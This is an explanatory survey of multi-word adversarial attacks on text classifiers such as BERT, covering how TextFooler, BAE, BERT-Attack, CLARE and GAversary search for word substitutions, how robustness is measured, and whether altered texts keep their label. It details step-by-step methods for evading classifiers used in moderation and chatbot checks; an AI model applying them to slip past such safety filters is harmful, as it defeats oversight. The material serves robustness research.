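# Robustness of text classifiers to multi-word adversarial perturbations under data augmentation

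## What is a multi-word adversarial attack on a text classifier?

A text classifier is a program that assigns a text to one of a fixed set of categories. It might label a film review "positive" or "negative", a news item "business" or "sports", or an online post "hateful" or "not hateful". Companies use text classifiers to filter spam, moderate posts and check what chatbots write. *Single Word Change is All You Need* (Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a classifier that detects when a chatbot gives financial advice or leaks sensitive information. Large language models can do this too, but more slowly. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026), a small classifier takes 5 to 50 milliseconds per decision, while a model that writes out its answer takes half a second to five seconds.

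Replacing a few words with near-synonyms can often change the category that a text classifier assigns, although a human reader would put the altered text in the same category as before. Researchers call the altered text an adversarial example and the procedure for finding it an adversarial attack. A one-word attack may change exactly one word, while a multi-word attack may change as many as it needs, within any limits set on it, and sometimes succeeds by changing only one. A common remedy is to add altered sentences to the training data. The main uncertainty is whether protection against one-word changes, or against one particular attack, extends to attacks that edit several words.

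### From words to class probabilities

Most experiments on this subject use BERT, a transformer neural network that Devlin, Chang and colleagues presented in *BERT* (2018), or a close relative such as DistilBERT (a smaller version) or RoBERTa (a similar design with longer training). A tokenizer first cuts the text into pieces from a vocabulary of 30,000, keeping common words whole and splitting rare ones, and puts a special marker at the front. Each piece has an embedding, a list of numbers (768 in the base-sized BERT) learned in training. The network adds one vector to this embedding for the piece's position and another to distinguish the two texts when the input is a pair.

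Twelve layers then rework the vectors. In each layer a mechanism called self-attention computes, for every position, a weighted mixture of information from all the other positions, so "good" ends up with a different vector in "not good" than in "very good". After the last layer, the vector at the opening marker, h, represents the whole text. One more step turns it into probabilities:

p(y | x) = softmax(W h + b)

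Here x is the text, y is a class, W is a matrix with one row per class, and b is a list with one number per class. The expression in brackets gives one score per class. Softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their total, so that they add up to 1. With two classes and scores of 2 and 0, the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12. The classifier outputs the most probable class, so with two classes the label flips when the probability of the correct class drops below one half.

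BERT is trained in two stages. In pre-training, Devlin and colleagues selected 15% of the pieces in a large collection of books and Wikipedia articles, hid most of them, and trained the network to recover the originals from the words on both sides. A network trained this way is called a masked language model. Given "The food was ___", it returns a probability for every entry in its vocabulary. The second stage, fine-tuning, adds the matrix W and adjusts all the parameters on labelled examples of the task. Three of the four attacks below also use a masked language model to propose replacement words.

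### Adversarial examples and the attacker's access

The usual formal definition comes from Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, the paper that introduced the attack TextFooler. For a classifier F and a text X that it classifies correctly, a valid adversarial example X′ satisfies

F(X′) ≠ F(X) and Sim(X′, X) ≥ ε

where Sim measures how similar the two texts are and ε is a minimum that the attacker sets. In practice Sim is usually the cosine similarity between two vectors from the Universal Sentence Encoder, a separate network that maps a sentence to a vector. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *TextAttack*, show a clean case. A BERT-based classifier rated "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence. After TextFooler replaced "perfect" with "spotless", the classifier rated the sentence negative with 100% confidence.

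The true label should stay the same after an attack, but the definition does not require a person to check this. It requires only a high similarity score, which a text can get even if its true label has changed. *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) gives the example "the food was good", where a masked language model may well replace "good" with "bad". The new word fits the grammar and context but reverses the sentiment, so a classifier that then answers "negative" is correct. Much of the design of these attacks is meant to exclude such replacements.

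How an attacker searches depends on how much of the classifier is within reach. *PivotAttack* (2026) distinguishes three settings:

- With white-box access the attacker can compute gradients, which describe how the classifier's error would respond to a small change in each number of the input. HotFlip, an attack from 2018, uses them to select character changes.
- In the soft-label setting the attacker can only submit texts and read the class probabilities.
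- In the hard-label setting the attacker gets the final label and nothing else, so a change that merely weakens the classifier's confidence leaves no trace.

TextFooler, BAE, BERT-Attack and CLARE all use the classifier's output probabilities. They date from 2019 and 2020 and are still regularly used. *destroR* (2025) calls TextFooler and BAE standard baselines, and *WADBERT* (2026) runs all four against a classifier that detects malicious web requests.

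### The parts of an attack

Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, describe an attack as having three parts. A transformation generates possible changes, such as swapping a word for a synonym. Constraints filter out changes that alter the meaning or break the grammar. A search method determines which of the remaining changes to try, in what order, and which to keep. Morris and colleagues, whose TextAttack library contains 16 published attacks in this form, add a goal function that defines success. The attacks discussed here succeed if the classifier gives any wrong label.

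Separating an attack's search method from its constraints helps in reading the literature, because an attack can look stronger for reasons unrelated to its search. Looser constraints, for example, allow more candidates and so give the attack more chances to flip the label. In *Searching for a Search Method*, Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) found that papers often changed the search method and the constraints together. The TextFooler paper, for instance, compared its results with those of an earlier attack that filtered its candidates differently.

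### TextFooler, step by step

TextFooler makes its changes one word at a time:

1. Delete each word in turn and record how far the probability of the correct class falls. That fall is the word's importance. If the deletion alone flips the label, the gain in the wrong class counts as well.
2. Sort the words by importance and drop stop words such as "the" and "when".
3. For the most important word, collect up to 50 nearest neighbours in a set of word embeddings built for finding synonyms, keeping only those with a cosine similarity above 0.7.
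4. Discard candidates with a different part of speech.
5. Put each remaining candidate into the sentence and discard it if the sentence similarity falls below the threshold.
6. If any candidate flips the label, choose the one that leaves the sentence most similar to the original, and stop. Otherwise keep the candidate that lowers the correct class's probability the most, provided it lowers it at all, and go back to step 3 with the next word.

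The attack fails if it runs out of words to try. In the paper's prose, step 5 compares each candidate sentence with the original, but in its pseudocode, step 5 compares the candidate with the text as altered so far. This matters for multi-word changes because, under the pseudocode, each change can pass the filter while the total drift from the original grows.

An invented review shows the loop at work. All the probabilities are made up.

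"The plot is thin but the acting is truly wonderful."

Suppose a classifier gives a text containing the words "truly", "wonderful" and "acting" a 0.94 probability of being positive. Deleting "wonderful" lowers that to 0.55, deleting "acting" to 0.80 and deleting "truly" to 0.88, so TextFooler starts with "wonderful". No synonym that passes the filters flips the label, so TextFooler keeps "terrific", which lowers the probability the most. It then replaces "acting" with "performance", and the label flips.

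| Text | Probability of "positive" | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The plot is thin but the acting is truly wonderful | 0.94 | positive |
| The plot is thin but the acting is truly terrific | 0.63 | positive |
| The plot is thin but the performance is truly terrific | 0.38 | negative |

A human reader would call all three versions favourable. Suppose also that "performance" gives 0.85 with "wonderful" left in place. Then neither replacement succeeds alone, and the attack works only because the first one removed most of the classifier's margin.

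When no synonym of the top-ranked word flips the label, TextFooler keeps the best one and moves to the next word, without checking whether a single change elsewhere would have been enough. It may therefore change three words in a text when changing one would have flipped the label.

### Replacements from a masked language model

TextFooler draws synonyms from a fixed list that does not depend on the surrounding sentence. Garg and Ramakrishnan give the example of the review "This film offers many delights and surprises", which TextFooler turned into "This flick citations disparate revel and surprises". Their attack, BAE, masks the word and uses BERT to fill the gap, which produced "This movie offers enough delights and surprises". Like TextFooler, BAE ranks words by the effect of deleting them. It considers BERT's top 50 predictions and requires a sentence similarity of at least 0.8, plus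 a matching part of speech for replacements. It can also insert a new word before or after an existing one. BAE-R only replaces words, BAE-I only inserts them, BAE-R/I does either at each position, and BAE-R+I replaces a word and then inserts another beside it.

BERT-Attack (Li, Ma and colleagues, *BERT-ATTACK*, 2020) only replaces words. It ranks words by importance, masking each one instead of deleting it, and considers only a set percentage of the most important. It differs from BAE mainly in leaving the chosen word visible when BERT generates alternatives. If "cat" is masked in "I like the cat", BERT has no information about the original word, and "dog" fits just as well. Leaving the word visible makes the candidates closer to it in meaning. It also saves time, since one pass through BERT yields candidates for every position. When the tokenizer has split a rare word into pieces, BERT-Attack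 combines the candidates for each piece and uses BERT to rank the combinations by plausibility. BERT does not distinguish synonyms from antonyms, so for sentiment tasks the attack uses a dictionary to remove antonyms.

CLARE has the widest range of edits. In the version that Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020) describe in *Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack*, a distilled RoBERTa fills the gaps, and there are three ways to make one:

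- *Replace* masks a word.
- *Insert* puts a mask after a word, as when "I recommend" becomes "I highly recommend".
- *Merge* covers two neighbouring words with a single mask, so that "New York" might become "York" or "Seattle".

A candidate word must have a high enough probability under the masked language model and keep the sentence similar enough to the original. *A Context-Aware Approach for Textual Adversarial Attack* (2022) gives CLARE's thresholds as 0.005 for probability and 0.7 for similarity. Among the candidates that pass, CLARE picks the one that gives the correct class the lowest probability. A text of n words thus offers up to 3n edits, up to three at each position. CLARE keeps the best edit at each position, sorts these by their effect on the classifier, and applies them in that order until the predicted label changes or it reaches a set number of edits.

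| Attack | Ranks positions by | Source of new words | Edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | effect of deleting the word | synonym embeddings | replace |
| BAE | effect of deleting the word | BERT, word masked | replace, insert |
| BERT-Attack | effect of masking the word | BERT, word visible | replace |
| CLARE | effect of the best actual edit | distilled RoBERTa, gap masked | replace, insert, merge |

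CLARE changes fewer words than TextFooler because of how it ranks edits. Its first edit is the most damaging single edit among all its candidates, so on a two-class task it will find a one-edit adversarial example whenever its candidates include one. TextFooler can miss such an example. In the CLARE paper's own tests on news items averaging 46 words, TextFooler altered 23.3% of the words in its successful examples (roughly eleven words), BERT-Attack 7.9% (fewer than four) and CLARE 6.1% (about three).

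### How many variants one sentence has

Take a text of N words in which each word has M acceptable substitutes. Each position then has M + 1 options, the original word or one of its substitutes, and the choices are independent. Multiplying them gives (M + 1)^N texts, one of which is the original, so the number of altered versions is

(M + 1)^N − 1

The invented review has ten words. If each word has five possible substitutes, there are 6^10 − 1 = 60,466,175 variants. Of these, 50 differ from the original in one word, 1,125 in two and 15,000 in three, while more than three quarters differ in eight or more. A 43-word text with 50 substitutes per word has more than 10^73 variants.

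No attacker can try every combination of substitutes, so attacks search greedily, settling one word before moving to the next. On the ten-word review, a search that ranks the words first needs at most 61 queries to the classifier: one for the original text, ten to rank the words by deleting each in turn, and 50 to test substitutes. A greedy search without the ranking compares every possible change at every step and may need 275 queries to test them. Beam search also compares every possible change at every step, but it carries several of the best partial solutions forward. Population methods such as genetic algorithms keep dozens of altered texts and recombine them.

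More extensive searches succeed somewhat more often but need many more queries. When Yoo and colleagues attacked BERT on short movie reviews by substituting dictionary synonyms, a greedy search that ranked words by the effect of deleting them succeeded on 54.0% of the texts, with an average of 40 queries. Beam search with eight partial solutions succeeded on 65.8% with 303 queries, and particle swarm optimization, a population method, on 65.4% with 2,078. Greedy search therefore misses some adversarial examples, including pairs of changes that work together although neither looks promising alone.

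The number of variants also prevents a defender from training on all of them. One short review has 60 million variants, about 500 times the 120,000 texts in the training set of AG News, a standard collection of news items. Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, call training on adversarial examples "extremely insufficient" for this reason. However, the constraints would reject many of those variants, and a classifier can learn from a few altered sentences to handle others that were not in its training data. Experiments are needed to measure how far this learning generalises.

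### Adding altered sentences to the training data

Data augmentation enlarges a training set with altered copies of its texts, each keeping the label of its original. Non-adversarial augmentation makes these copies without using the classifier. It may swap random words, or translate a sentence into German and back, which could turn the invented review into "The plot is thin, but the acting is really wonderful", still labelled positive. Adversarial data augmentation adds texts that an attack has altered to mislead the classifier. The classifier got "The plot is thin but the performance is truly terrific" wrong, so that text would be added to the training set, also labelled positive.

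### The recurring datasets

Studies in this area often use the same few public datasets. The text lengths for AG News, MR and IMDB below come from Jin and colleagues, and those for SST-2 and the hate-speech set come from Xu and colleagues.

| Dataset | Task | Classes | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | topic of a news item (world, sports, business, science and technology) | 4 | 43 |
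| MR | sentiment of a short movie review | 2 | 20 |
| SST-2 | sentiment of a sentence | 2 | 20 |
| IMDB | sentiment of a full-length movie review | 2 | 215 |
| Hate speech | hateful or not | 2 | 23 |

Some papers call the MR dataset Rotten Tomatoes. Its reported length also varies by source, and Xu and colleagues give an average of 32 words. Text length affects how many words a multi-word attack can change. An attack that may alter a tenth of a text can change two words of a 20-word MR review and 21 words of an average IMDB review.

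## How is robustness to these attacks measured?

To measure robustness, researchers run an attack on a set of test texts and count what happens. Five quantities appear in most papers:

- *Clean accuracy* is the share of unaltered test texts that the classifier gets right.
- *Attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of correctly classified texts for which the attack finds an adversarial example. Texts that the classifier already gets wrong do not count, since they leave nothing to flip.
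- *Accuracy under attack* is the share of all test texts that the classifier still gets right after the attack has tried to alter them.
- *Modification rate* is the share of a text's words that the attack changes, averaged over its successful examples.
- *Number of queries* is how often, on average, the attack submits a text to the classifier.

One equation links clean accuracy, success rate and accuracy under attack:

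accuracy under attack = clean accuracy × (1 − ASR)

It may hold only roughly in published tables. Li and colleagues, for example, compared many defences in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, measuring clean accuracy on the full test set but running the attacks on 1,000 texts drawn from it. Two further measures, flip capability (κ) and the one-word robustness score (ρ), apply only to one-word attacks.

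### A worked example

In a hypothetical test set of 100 texts, a classifier labels 90 correctly, so its clean accuracy is 90%. TextFooler attacks those 90 and changes the classifier's prediction on 72, a success rate of 72/90 = 80%. The classifier still labels 18 of the 100 texts correctly, so its accuracy under attack is 18%.

Of the 72 adversarial examples, 27 change one word, 27 change two, 9 change three and 9 change four. They change an average of two words per text (144/72), for a modification rate of 10%. The 27 one-word examples give a one-word success rate (ASR1) of 27/90 = 30%. A successful attack takes 40 queries on average, while a failed one, which runs through every word, takes 120. The average over all 90 texts is (72 × 40 + 18 × 120)/90 = 56 queries.

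Now suppose a defender retrains the classifier on augmented data. Clean accuracy stays at 90%, and TextFooler succeeds on 70 of the 90 texts. But only 7 of the new adversarial examples change a single word, and 8 change two. On average, they change four words and take 66 queries to find.

| | Original classifier | Retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Attack success rate | 80% | 78% |
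| Accuracy under attack | 18% | 20% |
| One-word success rate | 30% | 8% |
| Modification rate | 10% | 20% |
| Queries per text | 56 | 78 |

Success rate alone shows almost no benefit from the retraining, but the attacker now has to change twice as much of each text and can rarely succeed by changing only one word.

Augmentation can change one measure of robustness much more than another. Si, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Better Robustness by More Coverage*, attacked BERT on IMDB reviews with PWWS, another attack that substitutes synonyms. Adversarial data augmentation raised accuracy under attack only from 24.2% to 25.8%, but it raised the modification rate from 24.1% to 34.5%. With RoBERTa, accuracy under attack fell from 28.1% to 24.8%, which suggests that augmentation hurt, while the modification rate rose from 37.5% to 49.4%, which suggests that it helped. In the IMDB tests by Li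 and colleagues, augmentation raised TextFooler's average number of queries from 488 to 837, while its success rate fell from 89% to 80%.

The modification rate is averaged over successful attacks only, so it can rise even when the remaining texts are no harder to attack. For example, if a defence blocked the 27 one-word examples above and left the other 45 unchanged, the average would rise from 2 words to 2.6.

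### The limits on the attack

How much retraining appears to help depends on how many words the attack may change, so papers that set different caps could judge the same retraining very differently. When TextFooler may change at most 10% of the words, or two words per text, it succeeds on 54 of the 90 texts (60%) against the original classifier and on 15 (17%) against the retrained one. Without a cap, the rates are 80% and 78%.

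On very short texts, a cap on the share of words changed can limit every attack to a single word. In a ten-word review, a 30% cap allows three changes, but a 10% cap allows only one.

Published attacks differ widely in how many words they may change. TextFooler has no cap. In the TextAttack library, BERT-Attack may change up to 40% of the words, while *A2T*, which Yoo and Qi built for adversarial training, may change up to 10%, or up to four words if the text is short.

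To compare defences on equal terms, Li and colleagues gave every attack the same four limits:

- The sentence similarity between the original and the altered text must be at least 0.84.
- Each word has at most 50 candidate synonyms.
- The attack may change at most 30% of the words on AG News and 10% on IMDB.
- It may query the classifier at most 50 × L times for a text of L words.

The similarity limit of about 0.84 comes from earlier work, and its unusual value results from an error in TextFooler's code. The angular similarity of two vectors is 1 − θ/π, where θ is the angle between them in radians. As TextAttack's developers note, the original code left out the division by π. It required 1 − θ to be at least 0.5, so θ could be at most 0.5, which corresponds to a correct angular similarity of 1 − 0.5/π ≈ 0.84. The developers also found that the code accepted synonyms with a word similarity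 of 0.5, although the paper gives 0.7. Their own version of TextFooler compares windows of 15 words and skips the check for shorter texts, so it would not check similarity for a ten-word review.

To set limits on the number of synonyms and the share of changed words, Li and colleagues ran five greedy attacks on BERT, varying one limit at a time and measuring accuracy under attack. On AG News, accuracy fell as the number of synonyms rose, but hardly any further beyond 50. They set the limits on changed words in the same way. For texts of average length, these limits allow about 20 changed words on IMDB and 13 on AG News.

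The query limit is roughly the number of queries a greedy attack needs to try every synonym of every word, which is 2,200 for a 44-word AG News item. TextFooler used only 317 on average against an undefended BERT. The limit mainly restricts genetic algorithms and other population methods, which did poorly under it in preliminary tests.

All of these choices are based on how attacks perform against the classifier, so they do not show that a reader would still give a news item its original label after 13 of its 44 words had changed.

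### GAversary: a better search or looser rules?

A recent attack shows how hard it can be to tell whether an attack succeeds because of a strong search or generous limits. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) presents GAversary, a genetic algorithm. It starts with a population of altered copies of the text, each with up to five replaced words. In every round, it favours the copies that bring the classifier closest to a wrong label and combines them in pairs, with a 50% chance of keeping each replacement. It then replaces more words at random positions, choosing substitutes that fit the four words on either side. It stops when a copy flips the label or it reaches the maximum number of rounds.

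Singh and colleagues compared it with BAE and A2T on standard classifiers without any defence. WordCNN in the table is a convolutional network, a simpler design than BERT.

| Dataset and classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under A2T | Accuracy under BAE | Accuracy under GAversary | Words changed by BAE | Words changed by GAversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR, WordCNN | 76.8% | 44.3% | 27.6% | 5.8% | 12.9% | 21.4% |
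| MR, BERT | 84.2% | 59.8% | 36.5% | 19.5% | 13.7% | 20.7% |
| AG News, WordCNN | 91.6% | 82.2% | 73.9% | 56.9% | 6.7% | 13.1% |
| AG News, BERT | 95.1% | 82.9% | 81.6% | 73.2% | 7.3% | 12.3% |

In its best case, GAversary cut accuracy from 76.8% to 5.8%, while BAE cut it to 27.6%. GAversary changed about 1.7 times as many words as BAE in that case. The ratio was close to two only on AG News.

The edit count probably depends heavily on GAversary's design. Its modification rates come to about four words in a 20-word MR review and five or six in a 43-word news item, close to the five replacements with which the search begins. The algorithm does not reward undoing unnecessary replacements, so these figures do not show that the classifiers could withstand three changes.

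GAversary also works under looser rules, with no cap on changed words and no checks on part of speech or sentence similarity. The version of BAE in TextAttack checks part of speech and requires a similarity of about 0.94 within a 15-word window. A2T's checks are stricter still, and it also caps the number of changed words. Under its looser rules, GAversary replaced "portray" with "describes" in one review, which produced the ungrammatical "to describes themselves". Yet the average similarity scores on MR with BERT are almost the same, at 0.84 for GAversary and 0.85 for BAE.

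Singh and colleagues ran each attack only with its own constraints, so their results don't show how much of GAversary's lead comes from its looser rules. The closest test is in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, where Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) ran an older genetic algorithm and TextFooler's greedy search under identical constraints, against BERT on 1,000 MR reviews. With TextFooler's constraints, the genetic search succeeded on 95.0% and the greedy search on 91.1%. With much stricter constraints, the figures were 12.0% and 10.6%. Tightening the constraints therefore lowered the success rate by about 80 percentage points, while switching from greedy to genetic search raised it by between one and four points and took more than 40 times as many queries.

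On the same dataset and type of classifier, GAversary's accuracy figures imply a success rate of 77%, compared with 57% for BAE. This 20-point gap is much larger than the one Morris and colleagues found between search methods. Yoo and colleagues found a larger difference, with beam search beating greedy search by 12 points under equal constraints, but that would account for only a little over half of the gap. GAversary's search was also short, averaging 133 queries per text, while the older genetic algorithm used more than 3,000. Looser constraints and larger edits probably explain a substantial part of GAversary's lead. Running GAversary with BAE's constraints would test this.

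### Fresh attacks and replayed examples

Researchers also have to specify which classifier the attack targets. In a fresh attack, they attack the retrained classifier directly. Alternatively, they can attack the original classifier once and test every later version on the saved adversarial examples, which takes less computation.

Si and colleagues showed how misleading replay can be. They fine-tuned BERT, attacked it with TextFooler and saved the results. Then they fine-tuned two more BERT classifiers without any defence, using the same data and settings and changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training.

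| Accuracy under TextFooler | SST-2, replayed | SST-2, fresh | IMDB, replayed | IMDB, fresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original BERT | 5.7% | 5.7% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| New seed, first run | 45.4% | 3.5% | 76.6% | 1.6% |
| New seed, second run | 45.8% | 3.0% | 76.2% | 2.5% |

Classifiers retrained with only a new random seed are as fragile as the original under fresh attacks, yet they do very well on replayed examples, which were generated against the original. TextFooler stops as soon as the label flips, so its examples often lie just across the original classifier's decision boundary, and a slightly different boundary is enough to put many of them back on the correct side. A defence tested only by replay therefore has to do better than a change of seed before it can be considered effective. Si and colleagues had to email some researchers to find out whether their papers had used replayed examples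 or fresh attacks.

Replay is useful for approximating an attacker who cannot query the real classifier and practises on a substitute. Because the texts are fixed, people can also check every label. Wang, Xu and colleagues built such a set in *Adversarial GLUE* (2021). They kept only examples that fooled all three classifiers they attacked, to select texts that exploit weaknesses shared between models. A large BERT fine-tuned with a different seed scored 33% on the SST-2 texts, well below chance. The filter removes much of the advantage of a new seed, but a fixed set still cannot adapt to the particular weaknesses of a newly trained classifier.

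Some evaluations apply a fixed list of changes instead of searching for effective ones. Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026), in *Evasion Attacks*, tested a DistilBERT spam filter on a small set of spam messages altered by swapping characters, as in "netw0rk cust0mer", adding spaces and appending a harmless phrase. The filter still classified every message as spam. The paper describes this as a controlled evaluation and does not claim that the filter would withstand an attack. Unlike TextFooler's search, a fixed list does not use the filter's probabilities, so it may never change the words that most affect the classification.

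A failed search doesn't prove that the classifier is robust on that input, because a better search might have succeeded. If the adversarial examples are valid, accuracy under attack is an upper bound on the classifier's accuracy against the best possible attack with the same constraints.

### Do the altered texts keep their label?

Adversarial examples often fail to preserve the meaning of the original text. Morris and colleagues tested two attacks, TextFooler and the older genetic algorithm. They took 100 successful examples for each pairing of attack and dataset, and had ten online workers rate each one. The workers saw the original and altered texts side by side and rated whether the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Morris and colleagues set an average of 4 ("agree") as the standard. TextFooler's examples averaged 3.28 and the genetic algorithm's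 averaged 2.70.

Earlier studies often asked people how *similar* two texts were. This wording matters because people tend to call texts similar when they share most of their words, even if the meaning has changed.

A grammar checker found more errors in the altered text than in the original for half of TextFooler's examples. In a separate test on MR, workers shown a mix of original and altered reviews told them apart with 69% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

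One of TextFooler's successful attacks illustrates the problem. BERT classified a review calling a film "always watchable yet hardly memorable" as negative. When TextFooler replaced "hardly" with "just", BERT classified the review as positive, and a reader might well do the same.

Morris and colleagues then used further ratings to find stricter thresholds. Their adjusted attack keeps TextFooler's search but requires a word similarity of at least 0.9 and, using a different sentence encoder, a sentence similarity of at least 0.98. It also rejects any change that introduces a grammatical error. The target in every case below is BERT. Yelp is a collection of business reviews.

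| Dataset | Meaning preserved (1–5), TextFooler | Meaning preserved (1–5), adjusted | Success rate, TextFooler | Success rate, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |

The threshold on word similarity lowered the adjusted attack's success rate the most. Removing it raised the success rate on MR from 10.6% to 52.9%, compared with 28.7% after removing the sentence threshold and 11.6% after removing the grammar check.

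Valid adversarial examples still exist under the stricter rules. For example, BERT correctly rated "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" negative, and replacing "film" with "films" changed its prediction to positive. But the results suggest that much of TextFooler's reported success came from replacements that people would not accept as synonyms.

The drop probably overstates the problem for classification, because preserving meaning is a stricter requirement than preserving the label. Replacing "excellent" with "decent" changes a review's meaning, but the review remains favourable. Strict thresholds also reject some good replacements.

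Studies that look at the label itself find fewer failures, though still many. *Elephant in the Room* (2020) found that most attacks fooled their targets but did not properly preserve the original label. Wang and colleagues reported a higher rate, with around 90% of the examples from existing attacks changing the meaning or misleading human annotators. That figure is too high because it includes the 60–80% of examples that their automatic filters removed for failing to fool all three classifiers or for changing more than 15% of the words. Among the texts that reached the annotators, 30–40% failed because fewer than four of the five people agreed on a label, and another 20–30% failed because the agreed label differed from the original.

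*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) surveyed 378 people on texts from nine attacks and found that they recognised 60% of the adversarial texts as computer-altered. Being noticed would matter to an attacker who hopes to get past a human moderator, but an altered sentence can be clumsy and still have a clear label.

More recent attacks can still change a text's meaning. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) describes an attack that deletes words or replaces them with a masked language model's suggestions. Human judges found that 7% of the sampled texts kept their meaning, 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense. All of the samples came from a fact-checking dataset, where a small change can make a true statement false, and 96% of them targeted an adversarially trained RoBERTa. The attack may therefore preserve meaning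 more often on film reviews and against an undefended classifier.

*LBA* (2026) used GPT-4o to judge five attacks that have access only to the classifier's final label. On MR, the attacks scored between 61% and 66% on a measure meant to show whether they succeed by altering the meaning. If that measure is the share of altered reviews to which GPT-4o still gives the original label, it gave a different label to more than a third of them. Some of those will be GPT-4o's mistakes, since it mislabeled 8.5% of the unaltered reviews.

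Counting invalid adversarial examples, which change the text's true label, makes a classifier look more fragile than it is. If a third of the 72 adversarial examples in the invented test set were invalid, only 48 would count, and the attack's success rate would fall from 80% to 53%. The correct figure would lie between the two, because the attack might have found valid examples for some of those texts if it had kept searching.

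The error can also distort a comparison between two classifiers. TextFooler changed an average of four words to fool the retrained classifier and two to fool the original. Changing more words increases the risk of changing the true label, so more of the 70 successes against the retrained classifier are likely to be invalid than of those against the original. The retraining may therefore have helped more than the fall from 80% to 78% suggests.

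## How often is changing one word enough?

Attacks that are allowed to change many words often succeed after changing just one. Xu and colleagues (preprint 2024; *Expert Systems*, July 2025) noticed this when they ran TextFooler, BAE and CLARE against undefended BERT classifiers. They counted an altered text as a success only if its sentence similarity to the original was above 0.8.

| Dataset | Attack | Success rate | One-word success rate | Share of successes that change one word |
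|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | TextFooler | 65.2% | 11.1% | 17.0% |
| AG News | BAE | 19.3% | 6.9% | 35.8% |
| AG News | CLARE | 84.4% | 32.6% | 38.6% |
| MR | TextFooler | 72.4% | 35.6% | 49.2% |
| MR | BAE | 41.3% | 27.5% | 66.6% |
| MR | CLARE | 90.0% | 59.6% | 66.2% |

The last column is the one-word success rate divided by the success rate. This ratio is lower on AG News, probably in part because the texts are longer, so a single word carries less of the evidence. TextFooler's figures understate how often changing one word is enough, because its search can miss one-word examples.

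Chandler (2025), in *A new way to test how well AI systems classify text*, quotes Kalyan Veeramachaneni, one of the researchers, as saying that a one-word change was enough "most of the time". That holds for BAE and CLARE on MR, but on AG News all three attacks usually needed to change more than one word.

*Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* analyses 6,503 successful examples against three classifiers, one of them adversarially trained. Its figures imply that about 2,350 of these examples, or 36%, replace a single word. In *One Word is Enough*, Karmakar, Saha and colleagues (2026) moved documents up the rankings of neural search models by inserting or substituting one word related to the query, with success rates of up to 91%.

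### Two scores for one-word changes

An attack's success rate measures the share of texts whose classification it can flip, but not how many different words could have flipped each one. Xu and colleagues introduced two scores that count these words.

Take a vocabulary V and n sentences that the classifier labels correctly. For sentence i and vocabulary word j, we replace each word of the sentence in turn with word j, so a ten-word sentence gives ten altered versions. Let A_ij be 1 if the classifier mislabels at least one of these versions, and 0 otherwise.

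The flip capability κ of a word is the share of sentences that it can flip:

κ(w_j) = (1/n) Σ_i A_ij

The one-word robustness score ρ is the share of sentence and word pairs in which no placement flips the prediction:

ρ = (1/(n|V|)) Σ_i Σ_j (1 − A_ij)

It follows that ρ equals one minus the average κ. There are n|V| pairs, so the ones in the sum for ρ add up to n|V| and contribute exactly 1 after the division. The rest can be grouped by word:

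ρ = 1 − (1/|V|) Σ_j [(1/n) Σ_i A_ij] = 1 − (1/|V|) Σ_j κ(w_j)

Here is an invented case with four short reviews, all correctly classified as positive, and a vocabulary of three words.

| Review | "never" | "dull" | "plastic" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The acting is truly wonderful | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A charming and funny film | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| I enjoyed every minute | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The best thriller this year | 0 | 0 | 1 |
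| **κ** | **50%** | **25%** | **25%** |

The average κ is 33.3%, so ρ should be 66.7%. Counting directly gives the same answer, since 8 of the 12 entries are zeros.

### Estimating the scores

An exact calculation requires trying every word at every position in every sentence. Xu and colleagues cut BERT's vocabulary from 30,000 entries to 20,000 by leaving out punctuation and word fragments, but a 43-word news item still has 43 × 20,000 = 860,000 variants. On a single Nvidia V100 GPU, the calculation took 197 hours for about 1,000 AG News items (12 minutes each) and 115 hours for about 1,000 MR reviews (7 minutes each).

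Their faster method is EUBA, short for efficient upper bound algorithm. It handles one sentence at a time:

1. Mask each word in turn. For every masked version, compute the log probability of the correct class and its gradient with respect to the mask's embedding.
2. Use the gradient to estimate what the log probability would be with each vocabulary word in the masked position.
3. Sort all the substitutions, putting those with the lowest estimates first, and test them on the classifier in that order. Record each word that flips the label and skip it from then on. Stop after m failures in a row.
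4. Try the words that have flipped the most other sentences of the same class, each at its most promising position. Stop again after m failures in a row.

The estimate in step 2 is a first-order approximation, meaning that it treats the log probability as if it changed along a straight line:

u = log f(y | s_k) + g_k · (e_w − e_mask)

Here s_k is the sentence with position k masked, f(y | s_k) is the probability of the correct class y, g_k is the gradient, and e_w and e_mask are the embeddings of the new word and the mask. The dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the products.

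Suppose each embedding had only two numbers, with the mask at (0, 0), a probability of 0.9 for the masked sentence and a gradient of (−1, 0.5). For a word at (1.2, −0.4), the product is −1.4. Since log 0.9 is about −0.1, u is about −1.5, which corresponds to a probability of 0.22, so EUBA would test this word early. For a word at (−0.3, 0.4), the same formula gives an impossible probability of 1.48. The linear estimate is unreliable far from the mask, so EUBA uses it only to decide which words to test first.

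EUBA needs less computation than brute force because it computes one gradient per position instead of running the classifier for every word at every position. With the default m of 512, a sentence that no word can flip needs 1,024 tests after the masking step. Real sentences need more because each success resets the count of failures. On MR, EUBA averaged 12,242 queries per sentence, about 2% of what brute force would need for a 32-word review.

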